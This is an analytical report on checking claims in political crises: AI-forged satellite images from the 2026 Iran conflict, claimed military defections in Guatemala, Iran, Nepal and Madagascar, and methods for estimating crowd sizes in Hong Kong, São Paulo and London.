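The best-documented forgery of 2026 came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state. It published "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar that Iran had supposedly destroyed in Qatar. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image from February 2025 of a different base, in Bahrain. The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy, and Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, notes that a row of parked cars was in the same position in both. Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, so the forgery, like the Evin Prison video, gained credibility from a real attack.

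Other forgers used an X account with the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, to publish pictures of burning fuel sites in Qatar. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports that MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. In one picture, nearly every plume of smoke was at the same stage, which suggests that someone had copied a single plume several times. Similar forgeries had appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025.

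These forgeries showed war damage, but the same method could add a crowd to a real picture of a square. The best defence is an independent image from the same day. When pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger spread online, Vantor could refute them with its own photographs. Without fresh images, checkers have to improvise. Washington Post reporters compared Iranian pictures of damaged American bases with older Planet images and blurrier Copernicus ones, and judged the Iranian pictures genuine. This works for buildings because they stay damaged, but a crowd may be gone by the time the next satellite passes.

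### What view counts leave out

Most of what is known about the reach of these fakes comes from view counts, which don't show how many different people watched, where they were or whether they believed what they saw. The phone-light video had more than 60 million views on Instagram, but some of those viewers will have read its maker's statement that it was artificial. NewsGuard's total of 3.5 million views dates from six days into the shutdown, so few of the viewers can have been ordinary Iranians. At the price StratCom's researchers paid for views on X, 3.5 million would cost about €225.

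Comments are slightly better evidence of what viewers believed. The people who expressed solidarity with the invented Chinese protesters presumably thought they were real, unless the comments came from fake accounts, but nobody knows what share of viewers they represented. The Konstanz experiment with altered photographs measured perception, but only of a crowd's size.

A picture can also matter without going viral. In 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel removed several Iranian images that were very likely AI-generated. The images came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency. Other large German newspapers and broadcasters were also affected. An official who distrusts anonymous posts might well trust a photograph in a newspaper, and view counts on X don't include people who see it there.

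## Case reports of claimed defections in regime crises

Reports from real crises include officers who had to choose a side, but they show what people claimed about defections much more clearly than why anyone defected.

### A radio army in Guatemala

In 1954 the CIA set out to overthrow Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala's elected president. Árbenz had communist advisers, and his land reform had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company. The agency backed Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel with about 480 men. On 1 May, Guatemalan exiles working for the CIA began broadcasting as the Voice of Liberation. They claimed to be in a rebel camp in the jungle, but they recorded most of the programmes in Florida, and the CIA transmitted them from outside Guatemala.

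Castillo Armas invaded on 18 June. At Gualán, about 30 soldiers held off a rebel column four times as large, and at Puerto Barrios, police and armed dock workers defeated another. The announcers nevertheless described strong rebel columns closing in on the capital.

The CIA also exploited a real defector. David Atlee Phillips, who supervised the broadcasts, recalled in his memoirs that a Guatemalan pilot had fled the country but refused to appeal to his colleagues on air. Phillips's team got the pilot drunk, secretly recorded him describing what he would say, and broadcast an edited version. Árbenz then grounded his air force because he feared that more pilots would leave. If this account is right, the broadcast deprived Árbenz of the use of his air force without persuading any more pilots to defect.

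The army soon abandoned him too. The commanders he had sent to Zacapa to stop the invasion refused to fight and sent word that he should resign, which he did on 27 June.

Historians disagree about what moved these officers. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), say the CIA's deception played a large part in the collapse. Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed many of those involved for *Shattered Hope* (1991), argues that the officers knew how weak the rebels were but feared that the United States would invade if they defeated Castillo Armas. Nick Cullather, whom the CIA hired to write a history of the operation from its own files, also stresses their fear of American intervention.

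The course of the fighting favours Gleijeses. The officers at Zacapa were close to Gualán and could learn from their own side that a small garrison there had beaten the rebels. But the broadcasts could have frightened them even if they didn't believe the rebel army was large. Together with bombing raids by CIA aircraft, the broadcasts were evidence that the invasion had a powerful sponsor, which it did. The CIA tried a similar combination of exiles, radio and air raids against Cuba in 1961, and Fidel Castro's army stayed loyal. Castro had replaced the old officer corps, so the failure doesn't settle the argument about Guatemala, but it suggests that such broadcasts alone can't turn an army against its government.

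### How Pahlavi's figures grew

The exiled Iranian prince Reza Pahlavi has claimed far more defectors than the Voice of Liberation did. Covert accounts have promoted him online, but they are separate from his register of would-be defectors.

Reza Pahlavi announced his register for defectors in June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran. On 29 June he asked soldiers, police and officials to scan a QR code during a broadcast by the satellite channel Iran International and fill in a form. According to Iran International's *Exiled prince opens secure channel for Iranian security forces to defect* (2025), he warned them not to scan codes circulating on social media, presumably because the Iranian security services could set up a copy. He also said that hundreds had already joined.

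The figures rose quickly after that. In July Pahlavi told Politico's Ross that at least 50,000 people had registered. Iran International's *Exiled prince says 50,000 insiders back Iran regime change* (2025) repeated the number the same day without adding new evidence. In October he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that over 60,000 had applied in the first few weeks, and that he didn't know the current total (*A Conversation With Reza Pahlavi*, 2025). Middle East Forum's *Pahlavi Has Proven His Popularity but Not Organizational Competence* (2026) cites the figure he gave CNN in January, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes the one he gave the radio host Hugh Hewitt in February.

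| Date | Pahlavi's figure | How he described it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2025 | Hundreds | Had joined |
| 26 July 2025 | Over 50,000 | Had registered, not yet fully verified |
| 3 October 2025 | Over 60,000 "in the first few weeks" | Had applied and needed vetting |
| 24 January 2026 | Over 100,000 | Had reached out |
| 9 February 2026 | Over 160,000 | Had applied, "many" of them from the security forces, military and civil service |

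At face value, these figures imply about 1,850 new entries a day in the first four weeks, about 275 a day over the next six months, and 3,750 a day between 24 January and 9 February. A late surge is plausible, because the government had just killed thousands of protesters. But Pahlavi gave rounded minimums in interviews, and the description of who had registered also changed. Politico reported in July that the registrants were officials from the government and military. In February he said only that many of the applicants were such officials, so the larger figure may include an unknown number of ordinary citizens.

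Some entries may also come from Pahlavi's enemies. Shay Khatiri, who wrote the Middle East Forum article and is broadly sympathetic to Pahlavi, says that the Iranian government submits false claims to clog the process. The government has a motive, because each false entry makes real defectors harder to find. The total could therefore be badly inflated even if Pahlavi's staff counted every form honestly. Pahlavi told the Council on Foreign Relations that his team had to check for double agents.

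### The January protests as a test of support

Protests over inflation and the falling currency began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. Pahlavi then asked Iranians to demonstrate at 8 p.m. on 8 and 9 January. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Internet and phones cut in Iran as protesters heed exiled prince’s call* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls this the first test of whether he could sway the public.

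Large crowds did turn out. Witnesses told the Associated Press that people in neighbourhoods across Tehran began chanting at the appointed hour, and thousands were in the streets before the government cut communications. Ahram Online's *Iranians mass on Tehran avenue in major anti-govt protest* (2026) describes images verified by the news agency AFP that show a crowd filling part of a wide Tehran boulevard. Shahla (2026) reported in Bloomberg that footage from across the country showed hundreds of thousands of people marching. By 12 January there had been protests at 574 or more locations in 185 cities, according to *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026), an article from a Washington think tank hostile to the Iranian government.

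This turnout is much better evidence of sympathy than any number of online registrations, because the people who came risked their lives. The timing also links the crowd to Pahlavi more closely than a general rise in protests would.

It is still unclear how many of the protesters came because Pahlavi asked them to. The Associated Press noted that protests were under way in many places that day before 8 p.m., so some people would have been in the street anyway. Some of the crowd chanted that Pahlavi would return, but the agency could not tell whether this expressed support for him or nostalgia for the years before the 1979 revolution. Khatiri knew of no estimate of the number who responded, but guessed several million.

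Pahlavi has substantial but not overwhelming support in polls. In a June 2026 survey of 31,450 Iranians, cited in a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), about 48% viewed him favourably. The figure is only a rough guide, because the institute polls online and people living under a repressive government may not answer honestly.

The crowds helped persuade some wealthy people to fund Pahlavi, though not people the Iranian government depended on. Reuters reports that a group of Iranian-American business leaders began discussing financial support for him in January, after thousands of demonstrators had reportedly called out his name. Fewer than ten of them together gave more than $3 million. One donor said that businesspeople want a return on investment, and some of the group later became disillusioned.

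### Signs of defection during the crackdown

The security forces suppressed the protests within days, and even the lowest death toll implies that many of their members obeyed orders to shoot. *Iran's exiled crown prince asks Europe's help to end regime* (Rahn, 2026) cites a rights group's minimum of 3,379 protesters killed between 8 and 12 January. OSW's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026) puts moderate estimates at around 13,000, and Pahlavi claims up to 40,000.

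Pahlavi described the same weeks very differently. In Fox News' *Iranian protesters believe Trump is committed to doing what he promised*, he cited intelligence reports that many soldiers and paramilitaries had refused to carry out orders. On 16 January he told reporters that "large sections" of the army and security forces had "whispered" their loyalty to him. Both claims could be partly true. A soldier can refuse an order by calling in sick or aiming high, and nobody outside his unit would hear about it.

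Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran's clerical establishment still holds as protests rage*, found no fracture in the security elite. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, also found few credible indicators of high-level defections. The Iranian-American scholar Vali Nasr told Nakhoul that an uprising would need crowds in the streets for much longer and defections from part of the security forces.

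The most suggestive sign of desertion came on 9 January, when the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, threatened to put on trial any soldier guilty of "defiance, desertion, or disobedience". Someone later deleted the passage. The Long War Journal article treats the threat as evidence of deep anxiety and suggests that officials removed it to avoid causing panic. A nervous government might issue such a threat before anyone had deserted, so it is weak evidence that soldiers were leaving. Officials had reason to delete it whether or not soldiers were deserting, because any officer who read it would learn that his commanders thought others might desert.

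### A war without visible defections

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March Pahlavi told the military and police that this was their "last chance" to join the people, and asked Iranians to await his final call. *Iranians ask Trump* (Averre and Daftari, 2026) reports that the strikes did not cause a political or military collapse. After nearly two weeks of bombing, American intelligence agencies judged that the leadership was largely intact and still controlled the public (L'Orient Today, *US intelligence says Iran government is not at risk of collapse*, 2026).

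The government has survived since then. Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) concluded this in June. In August, Al-Shalchi and Myre's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (2026) reported that the government had taken an even harder line. On 30 November, Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) described it as militarily weakened but not toppled.

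The lack of visible defections counts against the idea that Pahlavi could bring over whole units on demand. It is weaker evidence about how many people had registered, because he had asked for patience until his final call, and a registered officer who did nothing in March may have been following instructions. In May, according to Washington Examiner's *Reza Pahlavi* (2026), Pahlavi also blamed his allies, arguing that contradictory messages from Trump and the Israeli prime minister had discouraged defections. An officer who cares mainly about who will win would hesitate if the attackers couldn't agree on whether they wanted an uprising.

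In September, Pahlavi told supporters in Toronto that many civil and military personnel had used secure channels to declare their break with the government (Iran International, 2026). The Levant Files' *Pahlavi’s “Quiet Defections” Claim Looks More Like Psychological Warfare Than News* (2026), a blog post, objects that he offered no names, documents or identifiable units, and that because he attributes the absence of public defections to secrecy, almost anything that happens would fit his claim. If secret defectors behave exactly like loyal officers, observing officers' behavior can't show whether any have defected.

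### The dispute over the register

Kazem Kazerounian and Hossein Saiedian, two American engineering and computer science professors, accuse Pahlavi of inventing Revolutionary Guard defectors in the Washington Examiner article *Iran crown prince’s phantom army of the Revolutionary Guard defectors exposed* (2026). They trace his claims to 2002, when he spoke of reaching clerics and Revolutionary Guards by phone, fax and email. In December 2018 he described increasingly frequent direct contact with "representatives" of the military and paramilitary forces, but in July 2026 he told Reuters that he had meant individuals who sent him private messages on social media. Kazerounian and Saiedian add that his X account accepts private messages from only 66 approved accounts, so strangers in the Guards could not have written to him there.

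The word "representatives" does suggest something more organised than unsolicited messages. The point about X is weaker, because Pahlavi was talking about messages he received years ago, and an account's present settings don't show what they were then. He also spoke of social media in general, not just X. Above all, the register dates from 2025 and doesn't use private messages on X, so an exaggeration about 2018 may damage his credibility but can't show that the register is empty.

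Pahlavi's office had already responded to a clip of the same interview in a statement published by Kayhan London (2026) on 21 July. The office said that the clip was selective and that his answer concerned the 2018 remarks. It said that specialists in technology, data and security run the register, and that tens of thousands of people from political, military and administrative institutions had signed up, including thousands from the armed forces. It also said that staff had confirmed the identity of some senior officials from their national identity cards, and that some registrants from the armed forces had died in the January uprising.

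Reuters withdrew the video because it had gone out before editing and review. That calls for caution about the clip, but the office's own statement includes the disputed answer, so both sides agree on what he said.

The office's description is more modest than the February figure. Even if "thousands" meant 5,000 members of the armed forces, they would equal about 0.5 per cent of the combined membership of the Guards and the Basij militia, which Nakhoul puts at close to a million. A few hundred well-placed officers could still matter a great deal, but the total doesn't show whether any are on the register.

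A copy of a colonel's identity card is limited evidence that he has defected. It shows that he exists but not that he sent it, since a security service could supply real cards for its own agents to use. Even if he did send it, he has only made a private promise, which he can later deny or abandon.

The office can't publish its list without endangering the people on it, but it could let a few trusted outsiders check a random sample in confidence. With a sample of 200, they could estimate the share of real insiders to within about seven percentage points. They would have to contact the people in the sample independently, or they would only be checking the paperwork.

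Pahlavi also said that he was in touch with "cell leaders" of more than a thousand groups inside Iran, but Reuters could not confirm how many worked with him. Khatiri wrote that Pahlavi had shown no evidence, even in private, of an organisation in Iran. None of this shows that he made up the register, but outsiders have had no way to check whether it is genuine.

### A vote on Discord in Nepal

In Nepal, an online crowd of unknown people visibly helped choose a government. On 8 September 2025, police killed 19 people during protests against corruption and a ban on social media. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, protesters burned the parliament building, and the army took over security in the capital.

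Thousands of young Nepalis then used the chat service Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government. The main server, Youths Against Corruption, had roughly 130,000 to 145,000 members. In a poll on 10 September, 7,713 accounts voted, 5% to 6% of the membership. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came first with 3,833 votes, just under half. The army chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, was meanwhile negotiating with protest representatives and the president. Karki took office on 12 September.

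Very little is known about who voted. Anyone with an account could join the server, many participants lived abroad, and the moderators had no reliable way to check voters' ages or nationalities, or whether anyone had voted twice. Outvoting Karki would have taken fewer than 4,000 fake accounts. If these cost as much to verify as accounts on X, the total would have been about $400. There is no good evidence that anyone did this.

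The result was therefore poor evidence of opinion in a country of about 30 million people. It was more useful for choosing a candidate. The protesters had no recognised leader, and the army needed to know whom they would accept. A public vote gave both sides a candidate everyone had heard of, and the negotiators could test her support by other means. Kathmandu's popular mayor, for example, endorsed her under his own name. A fake vote might have served the same purpose for a day or two, but it would probably have failed once real protesters publicly opposed the winner.

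The vote can't have caused the government's collapse, because Oli had already resigned. It also isn't evidence that anyone in the army changed sides. The army negotiated as an institution, under the same chief as before.

### A unit that joined the crowd in Madagascar

Soldiers in Madagascar defected publicly in October 2025. Young people had been protesting over water shortages and power cuts since 25 September. On 11 October, members of CAPSAT, an army unit based on the edge of the capital, published a video urging other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot. They then drove out in military vehicles, met the demonstrators and went with them to the central square, which the police had been stopping them from entering.

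One of their leaders, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, spoke to the crowd and to reporters. After an exchange of fire with gendarmes, he said that one of his men had died. The next day CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces and installed a new army chief, General Démosthène Pikulas, at a ceremony that the minister for the armed forces attended. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power. Randrianirina became president three days later.

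Three features let outsiders check this defection within hours:

- **Named officers.** Randrianirina gave his name and showed his face. If someone had invented his statement, the real colonel could have appeared and denied it.
- **Visible units.** CAPSAT had a known base, known vehicles and neighbours. Reporters could watch its soldiers arrive in the square, and other commanders could telephone the base.
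- **Acts that the soldiers could not take back.** They had called for disobedience on camera, joined a banned protest and exchanged fire with gendarmes. A court martial would hardly have accepted that they were still loyal.

An operator could now forge the video, including the colonel's face and voice, but could hardly fake the trucks in the square and the reporters beside them.

CAPSAT's broader claim, that it now commanded the whole army, was harder to check at first. It was only an announcement until other commanders accepted it. The ceremony with the minister made the claim far more credible because it put another named man on record.

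The three features can confirm a defection, but their absence doesn't rule one out. During Iran's internet shutdown, a battalion could have refused orders in a provincial town without any reporter finding out for days. An officer who quietly keeps his men in barracks may help an uprising a great deal without leaving any evidence.

### Whether the crowds caused the defections

A large crowd was neither sufficient nor necessary to split an army. Iran had huge crowds in January but no visible split in its security forces, and Guatemalan officers abandoned Árbenz although no crowd was demanding it. These comparisons don't measure how much a crowd contributes when other conditions are right.

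It is hard to isolate the effect of crowd size even in Madagascar, where defectors joined the crowd in person. CAPSAT, the unit that defected, had also mutinied in 2009 and helped bring Rajoelina to power, so its officers already knew a mutiny could succeed. Its soldiers lived with the same power cuts as the protesters and had orders to use force against people much like their own families. Randrianirina also had much to gain, since he ended up as president. CAPSAT might have acted with half as many people in the street, or stayed in barracks if another unit had been guarding the square.

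The armies also faced very different threats. Guatemalan officers feared an American invasion if they stayed loyal, while Iranian officers who deserted risked trial and might not have trusted the side that was bombing them. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Iran in January 2026 with smaller crowds, or in Guatemala in June 1954 without the radio station.

Only the Guatemalan case involved a large, well-documented deception aimed at officers, and it predates the internet. None of the four cases shows an officer changing sides because of fake accounts or AI-made footage.

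## Counting a crowd from the ground and the air

The size of a street crowd is much easier to check than the number of officers who have secretly changed sides. The street has a known area, only so many people fit on a square metre, and anyone with a good view can take a photograph. People still routinely exaggerate crowd sizes, but others can often catch the exaggeration within hours.

### Area times density

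In 1967 Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at Berkeley, wanted to know how many students were joining the protests there. The plaza where they gathered was marked with a grid, so he counted the squares the crowd covered and multiplied by the average number of students in each. According to *How many were there when it mattered?* (Watson and Yip, 2011), people still use his rule of thumb that a loose crowd has about one person per square metre, a solid crowd about two and a very dense crowd about four.

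Watson and Yip, two statisticians, applied the rule to a vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park in June 2011. The organisers claimed 150,000 people, a figure that Reuters and the BBC repeated, and the police estimated 77,000. The crowd had about 42,000 square metres to stand on, so the police figure implies 1.8 people per square metre. The organisers' figure implies 3.6, which would mean the whole area was packed as tightly as the front of a rock concert. Watson and Yip put the real density at slightly under two.

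Both the area and the density are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the relative error of the total is

√(a² + d²)

where a is the relative error of the area and d that of the density. An error of 5% in the area and 10% in the density gives about 11% in the total. Watson and Yip consider about 10% typical for an estimate from a reasonable photograph. They think two honest estimates could just about differ by a factor of two, so a gap of three to one usually means that somebody is guessing, exaggerating or counting something different.

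### Counting a march

A single photograph can miss most of a march, because the first marchers may have gone home before the last ones set off. Density also changes along the route. Counters therefore stand at a fixed point and record how many people pass during sampled minutes. Monocle describes Edward Tai of the University of Hong Kong doing this from a footbridge with a hand-held tally counter. If an average of 500 people pass each minute for four hours, the total is 120,000.

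A single counting point misses people who leave the march before reaching it or join after it. Researchers can phone a random sample of residents afterwards, ask those who marched whether they passed the point, and scale up the count. But few residents will have marched, so this takes many calls. In a tense political situation, people may also be afraid to tell a stranger that they were there.

Watson and Yip prefer two counting points, A and B, with B near the end of the route. The estimate is

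N = N(A) + N(B) × (1 − q)

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers who passed each point and q is the share of people at B who had also passed A. Interviewers at B find q by asking marchers where they joined. Suppose 100,000 people passed A, 90,000 passed B, and 80% of those at B had come past A. The total is 100,000 + 90,000 × 0.2 = 118,000. If each count is accurate to 2% and the interviewers question 1,000 people, the standard error is about 2,300, or 2% of the total. The formula leaves out anyone who joined and left between the two points.

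Yip, Watson and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of the Number of People in a Demonstration*, developed this kind of count for Hong Kong's annual 1 July march. They found it quicker than other methods and less open to bias. The 2006 count had a standard error of 2% and was close to the police figure.

### Hong Kong's rival totals

Organisers of the 1 July march usually claimed two to three times as many people as the police did, and sometimes more.

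| Year | Organisers | Police | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 530,000 | 200,000 | 165,000–200,000 and 105,000–120,000 |
| 2014 | 510,000 | 98,600 (peak only) | 122,000–172,000 |
| 2019 | 550,000 | 190,000 | 265,000 |

The 2004 figures come from *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* (2005), a collection of press reports. The organisers announced 350,000 people at 5 p.m., 400,000 at 6:40, 450,000 at 6:55 and 530,000 at 9:20. If these totals were accurate, more than 3,300 people joined every minute between 6:40 and 6:55. Foreign newspapers printed different totals depending on their deadlines. The organisers said the police had taught them how many people it takes to fill the park and the route. The police wouldn't explain the gap or publish their own method.

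Yip's team produced the higher of the two research estimates for that year. A spokeswoman for the organisers accused academics who gave such low numbers of betraying the marchers. The lower estimate came from John Bacon-Shone, also at the University of Hong Kong, who counted people in photographs from a footbridge at Admiralty. A count from one footbridge misses everyone who left the march before reaching it, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the two estimates were much closer to each other than either was to 530,000.

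In 2014 the police published only the peak number present, while the organisers published a total, so the two figures measured different things. The researchers also estimated a total, and even compared with that, the organisers' figure was three to four times as large. According to Ng and Ng, the organisers had averaged the counts of three volunteer teams. Yip called the organisers' method "almost impossible".

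Independent counts don't always support the police figure. Reuters' *Mass movement* (2019) gives the police and organisers' figures for that year's march. South China Morning Post's *How AI helps count accurate crowd numbers in Hong Kong protests* (2019) reports a count of 265,000 by Yip and two colleagues, who used image-recognition software. Their count was about 40% above the police figure and less than half of the organisers'.

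### Marking every head from a drone

Brazil's best-known crowd counter is the Monitor do Debate Político no Meio Digital, a research group at the University of São Paulo that studies online political debate. At a rally, the group photographs the crowd from the air at set times. It picks photos that together cover the whole crowd without overlapping, cuts each into eight pieces, and runs a neural network called P2PNet on every piece.

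*Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes P2PNet, a network trained on photographs in which people had put a dot on each head. Given a new picture, the network proposes far more points than there are heads and assigns each point a confidence score. The count is the number of points that score above 0.5. During training, each real head is matched to a separate point. Otherwise, one point could stand for several heads and make the count too low, or several points could settle on the same head and make it too high.

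The Monitor's report on the rally of 25 February 2024 (Ortellado, Moretto and Siqueira, 2024, in *Estimativa de Público*) gives the method a precision of 72.9% and an accuracy of 69.5% in identifying individuals. Song and colleagues had reported the same two percentages for NWPU-Crowd, a public collection of crowd photographs, so the figures almost certainly don't come from tests in São Paulo. Precision is the share of the network's points that are on a real head. What the report calls accuracy is what Song and colleagues call recall, the share of real heads that the network finds.

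A network that misses three heads in ten can still count fairly well, because the points it places where there is no head can nearly make up for the people it misses. In a crowd of 1,000, it would find 695 heads. If those heads account for 72.9% of the points it places, it places about 953 points in all, so its count is less than 5% too low. The two errors might not balance as well in a different kind of picture.

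The Monitor also states an average error of 12% for the count itself. Researchers calculate such a figure by running the software on test pictures in which the true number is known and averaging the percentage errors, ignoring whether each count was too high or too low. Ortellado and colleagues say the figure applies to aerial pictures of more than 500 people but don't name the test set. The group uses 12% of the total as its margin of error. Since 12% is an average, the software must do worse than that on some pictures. Random errors partly cancel when the group adds up dozens of pieces, but an error that affects every piece in the same direction doesn't.

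### The São Paulo rally of 25 February 2024

Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro called a rally on Avenida Paulista, São Paulo's main avenue, while he was under investigation for plotting a coup. He had told supporters that a photograph of the event would be its most important part, according to The Irish Times' *Bolsonaro rally exposes a weakened political leader* (2024). The Monitor estimated a peak of 185,000 people at 3 p.m. According to Jornal da Chapada, the state's security office said 600,000 people had been on the avenue, or 750,000 including nearby streets.

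The avenue's dimensions help to judge these figures. *Nova Paulista*, a bulletin by Bornsztein and Espel from the city's traffic agency, gives the avenue's length as 2,500 metres. The avenue has two carriageways of 12.6 metres each, a central strip of 2.4 metres, and pavements 10 metres wide along most of it. With a 10-metre pavement on each side, the full width is 47.6 metres and the area is about 119,000 square metres.

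| Claimed crowd | Area at 2 per m² | Area at 4 per m² | Area at 6 per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185,000 | 92,500 m² (78% of the avenue) | 46,250 m² (39%) | 30,800 m² (26%) |
| 600,000 | 300,000 m² (252%) | 150,000 m² (126%) | 100,000 m² (84%) |
| 750,000 | 375,000 m² (315%) | 187,500 m² (158%) | 125,000 m² (105%) |

At four people per square metre, 600,000 people would not fit on the avenue even if they covered every pavement from end to end. They would fit at six per square metre, which is 50% denser than Jacobs's densest category, but they would fill 84% of the avenue even if kiosks, trees and loudspeaker trucks took up no room. The figure of 750,000 includes people in side streets. At four per square metre, the extra 150,000 people would have needed another 37,500 square metres.

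The crowd doesn't seem to have filled the avenue. A user's note on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), cites a report by the news site Metrópoles that people occupied about 10 of the 18 blocks and were densest in four of them. The note is a weak source, but its figures allow a rough check. If the blocks are equally long, ten of them cover about 66,000 square metres, and 600,000 people would have stood nine to the square metre. With four people per square metre in the four densest blocks and two in the other six, the total would be about 185,000. The inputs are too rough for the close match with the researchers' figure to mean much, but they make that figure plausible and the security office's figure very hard to believe.

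### The count at five o'clock

The figure of 185,000 people at 3 p.m. also has a weakness. Ortellado and colleagues photographed the avenue 43 times between 3 and 5 p.m. and selected 11 of the photos. They report that "our count" at 5 p.m. found 45,030 people, give or take 5,400. But they call the 3 p.m. figure an estimate, give no margin of error for it, and don't explain how they derived it.

They may have run the same software on the earlier photographs, and a 12% error would then give a range of roughly 163,000 to 207,000. Or they may have measured how much of the avenue was full at 3 p.m. and multiplied that area by a density. News reports described P2PNet and its 12% error alongside the figure of 185,000, which made the figure look better documented than it was.

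If both figures are right, three-quarters of the crowd left within two hours. That is possible, because Bolsonaro spoke shortly after 4 p.m. and many people would have gone home once he finished. It is a little odd that the crowd was largest an hour before the main speech, though people may have been moving between the avenue and the side streets. The area calculation is the stronger reason to accept a figure near 185,000, since it doesn't depend on the missing explanation.

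### Peak and total attendance

Organisers who face an awkward peak figure can reply that people came and went all day. The total can indeed be much larger than the peak. It is roughly

total = average number present × length of the event ÷ average stay

Suppose an average of 120,000 people were on Avenida Paulista at any given time over five hours. If each person stayed two and a half hours, 240,000 came in total. A total of 600,000 would require an average stay of only one hour, which seems unlikely when most had come to hear one man speak.

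The organisers of a New Year's party on the same avenue took the argument further. According to SPTuris, the city's tourism company, they claimed that over two million people attended, citing the continuous flow of people during the seven-hour programme. At four people per square metre, the avenue holds about 476,000. It would have had to fill more than four times, with the average guest staying for an hour and forty minutes, on a night when many people presumably wanted to be there at midnight.

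An official who hears a crowd figure should ask whether it is a peak or a total, and when the peak occurred. A commander planning to clear a square cares about the peak, because those are the people his soldiers will meet.

### Later rallies in São Paulo and London

The Monitor has kept counting Bolsonaro's supporters, and no later figure here comes close to 185,000.

| Date | Place | Monitor's figure |
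|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2024 | Avenida Paulista | 185,000 |
| 16 March 2025 | Copacabana, Rio de Janeiro | 18,300 |
| 6 April 2025 | Avenida Paulista | 44,900 |
| 29 June 2025 | Avenida Paulista | 12,400 |
| 7 September 2026 | Avenida Paulista | 28,500 |

Congresso em Foco (2025) reported the Copacabana count. *O menor ato de Bolsonaro em SP* (Correio Braziliense, 2025) reports the next two, with a margin of 1,500 for the June rally. *Thousands of Brazilians rally for Bolsonaro in tight presidential race against Lula* (Araujo, 2026) reports the last, and adds that a similar event in 2025 drew about 42,000 people. By September 2026, Bolsonaro was under house arrest after a conviction over the coup plot, and his son Flávio was running for president in his place. It was also chilly that day.

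The early 2024 figure is more than four times as large as any of the others and has the least explanation. The decline since then is probably real, because the later crowds are so much smaller, but the exact size of the drop depends on a number that outsiders can't reproduce.

Claims in London have been even further apart. On 16 May 2026, the organisers of the Unite the Kingdom march claimed that millions had come. The police estimated about 60,000, down from 150,000 the year before, according to Thai PBS's *AI-generated video claims to depict “massive UK protest for Palestine”* (2026). At four people per square metre, two million people would fill a street 30 metres wide for almost 17 kilometres, while 60,000 would fill 500 metres. Two million people could come and go over several hours without all being present at once, but that doesn't easily explain a gap of more than thirty to one.

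Organisers of a pro-Palestinian march in London on the same day claimed that at least 250,000 people attended. Reporters cited a police figure of 30,000 alongside this claim, but that figure was a forecast made before the march, so it is poor evidence of how many people came.

### Trees, darkness and selected pictures

Software can't mark a head that isn't visible in the image. Watson and Yip compare people hidden by trees, buildings or darkness to people who don't answer a survey, because in both cases the researcher has to guess about the missing people. If branches cover 15% of a crowd, the count will be about 15% too low no matter how many frames the team takes. Large flags and umbrellas cause the same problem.

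Darkness is worse because it can hide nearly everyone. An ordinary drone camera would have captured little at the 8 p.m. protests that Reza Pahlavi called in Iran in January 2026. A team on the ground could hardly have published its pictures during the internet shutdown. Claims about the turnout differed widely, and there was no count to check them against.

The choice of pictures can also distort a count, even if none are forged. Suppose a team adds up the counts from 11 consecutive frames, each overlapping the next by a fifth. The frames cover only as much ground as nine separate ones, so the total is 22% too high if the crowd is evenly spread. A government could deliberately understate a crowd by releasing photographs from two hours before the peak. On 25 February 2024, someone who used only the 5 p.m. pictures would have reported a quarter of the estimated peak.

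The Monitor takes its own photographs, which is an important safeguard because the software will count heads in an enlarged or invented crowd as readily as in a real one. If one side in the dispute supplied the pictures, a precise-looking total with a margin of error might make a forged picture more convincing than it would be alone.

### Counters with an interest in the result

The security office of São Paulo's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, reported that 750,000 people attended the rally. According to The Brazilian Report's *Bolsonaro still commands followers, but what good will that do him?*, people disputed the figure because the governor was one of the main speakers and because the office had not been open about its method.

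In September 2021, under a governor from a different party, the same office estimated the crowd at a Bolsonaro rally on the avenue at 125,000. ABCD Jornal reported that the office said at the time it had used aerial images, maps and location data. The 2024 crowd may well have been larger, but 600,000 is nearly five times the earlier figure for an avenue of the same size.

The state police in Rio de Janeiro once estimated almost 22 times as many people at a Bolsonaro rally as the researchers did. A legislator took the matter to prosecutors, according to a headline collected in *Parada LGBTQIA+: pesquisadores calculam auge de público em 73,6 mil pessoas*.

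The researchers have faced accusations too. Jornal do Campus (2024), a student newspaper at the University of São Paulo, described the argument over the February count as a clash between the university and the far right. One test of bias is whether a team also reports disappointing figures for the other side. Congresso em Foco's *Grupo da USP aponta 6,6 mil em ato por prisão de Bolsonaro* (2025) reported that the Monitor counted only 6,600 people at a left-wing rally in March 2025 calling for Bolsonaro's imprisonment. In 2022 the Monitor had counted 64,600 people at a Bolsonaro rally in Copacabana and 58,200 at Lula's victory party in São Paulo. These counts are evidence against a bias toward the left, though they don't prove that the group is neutral.

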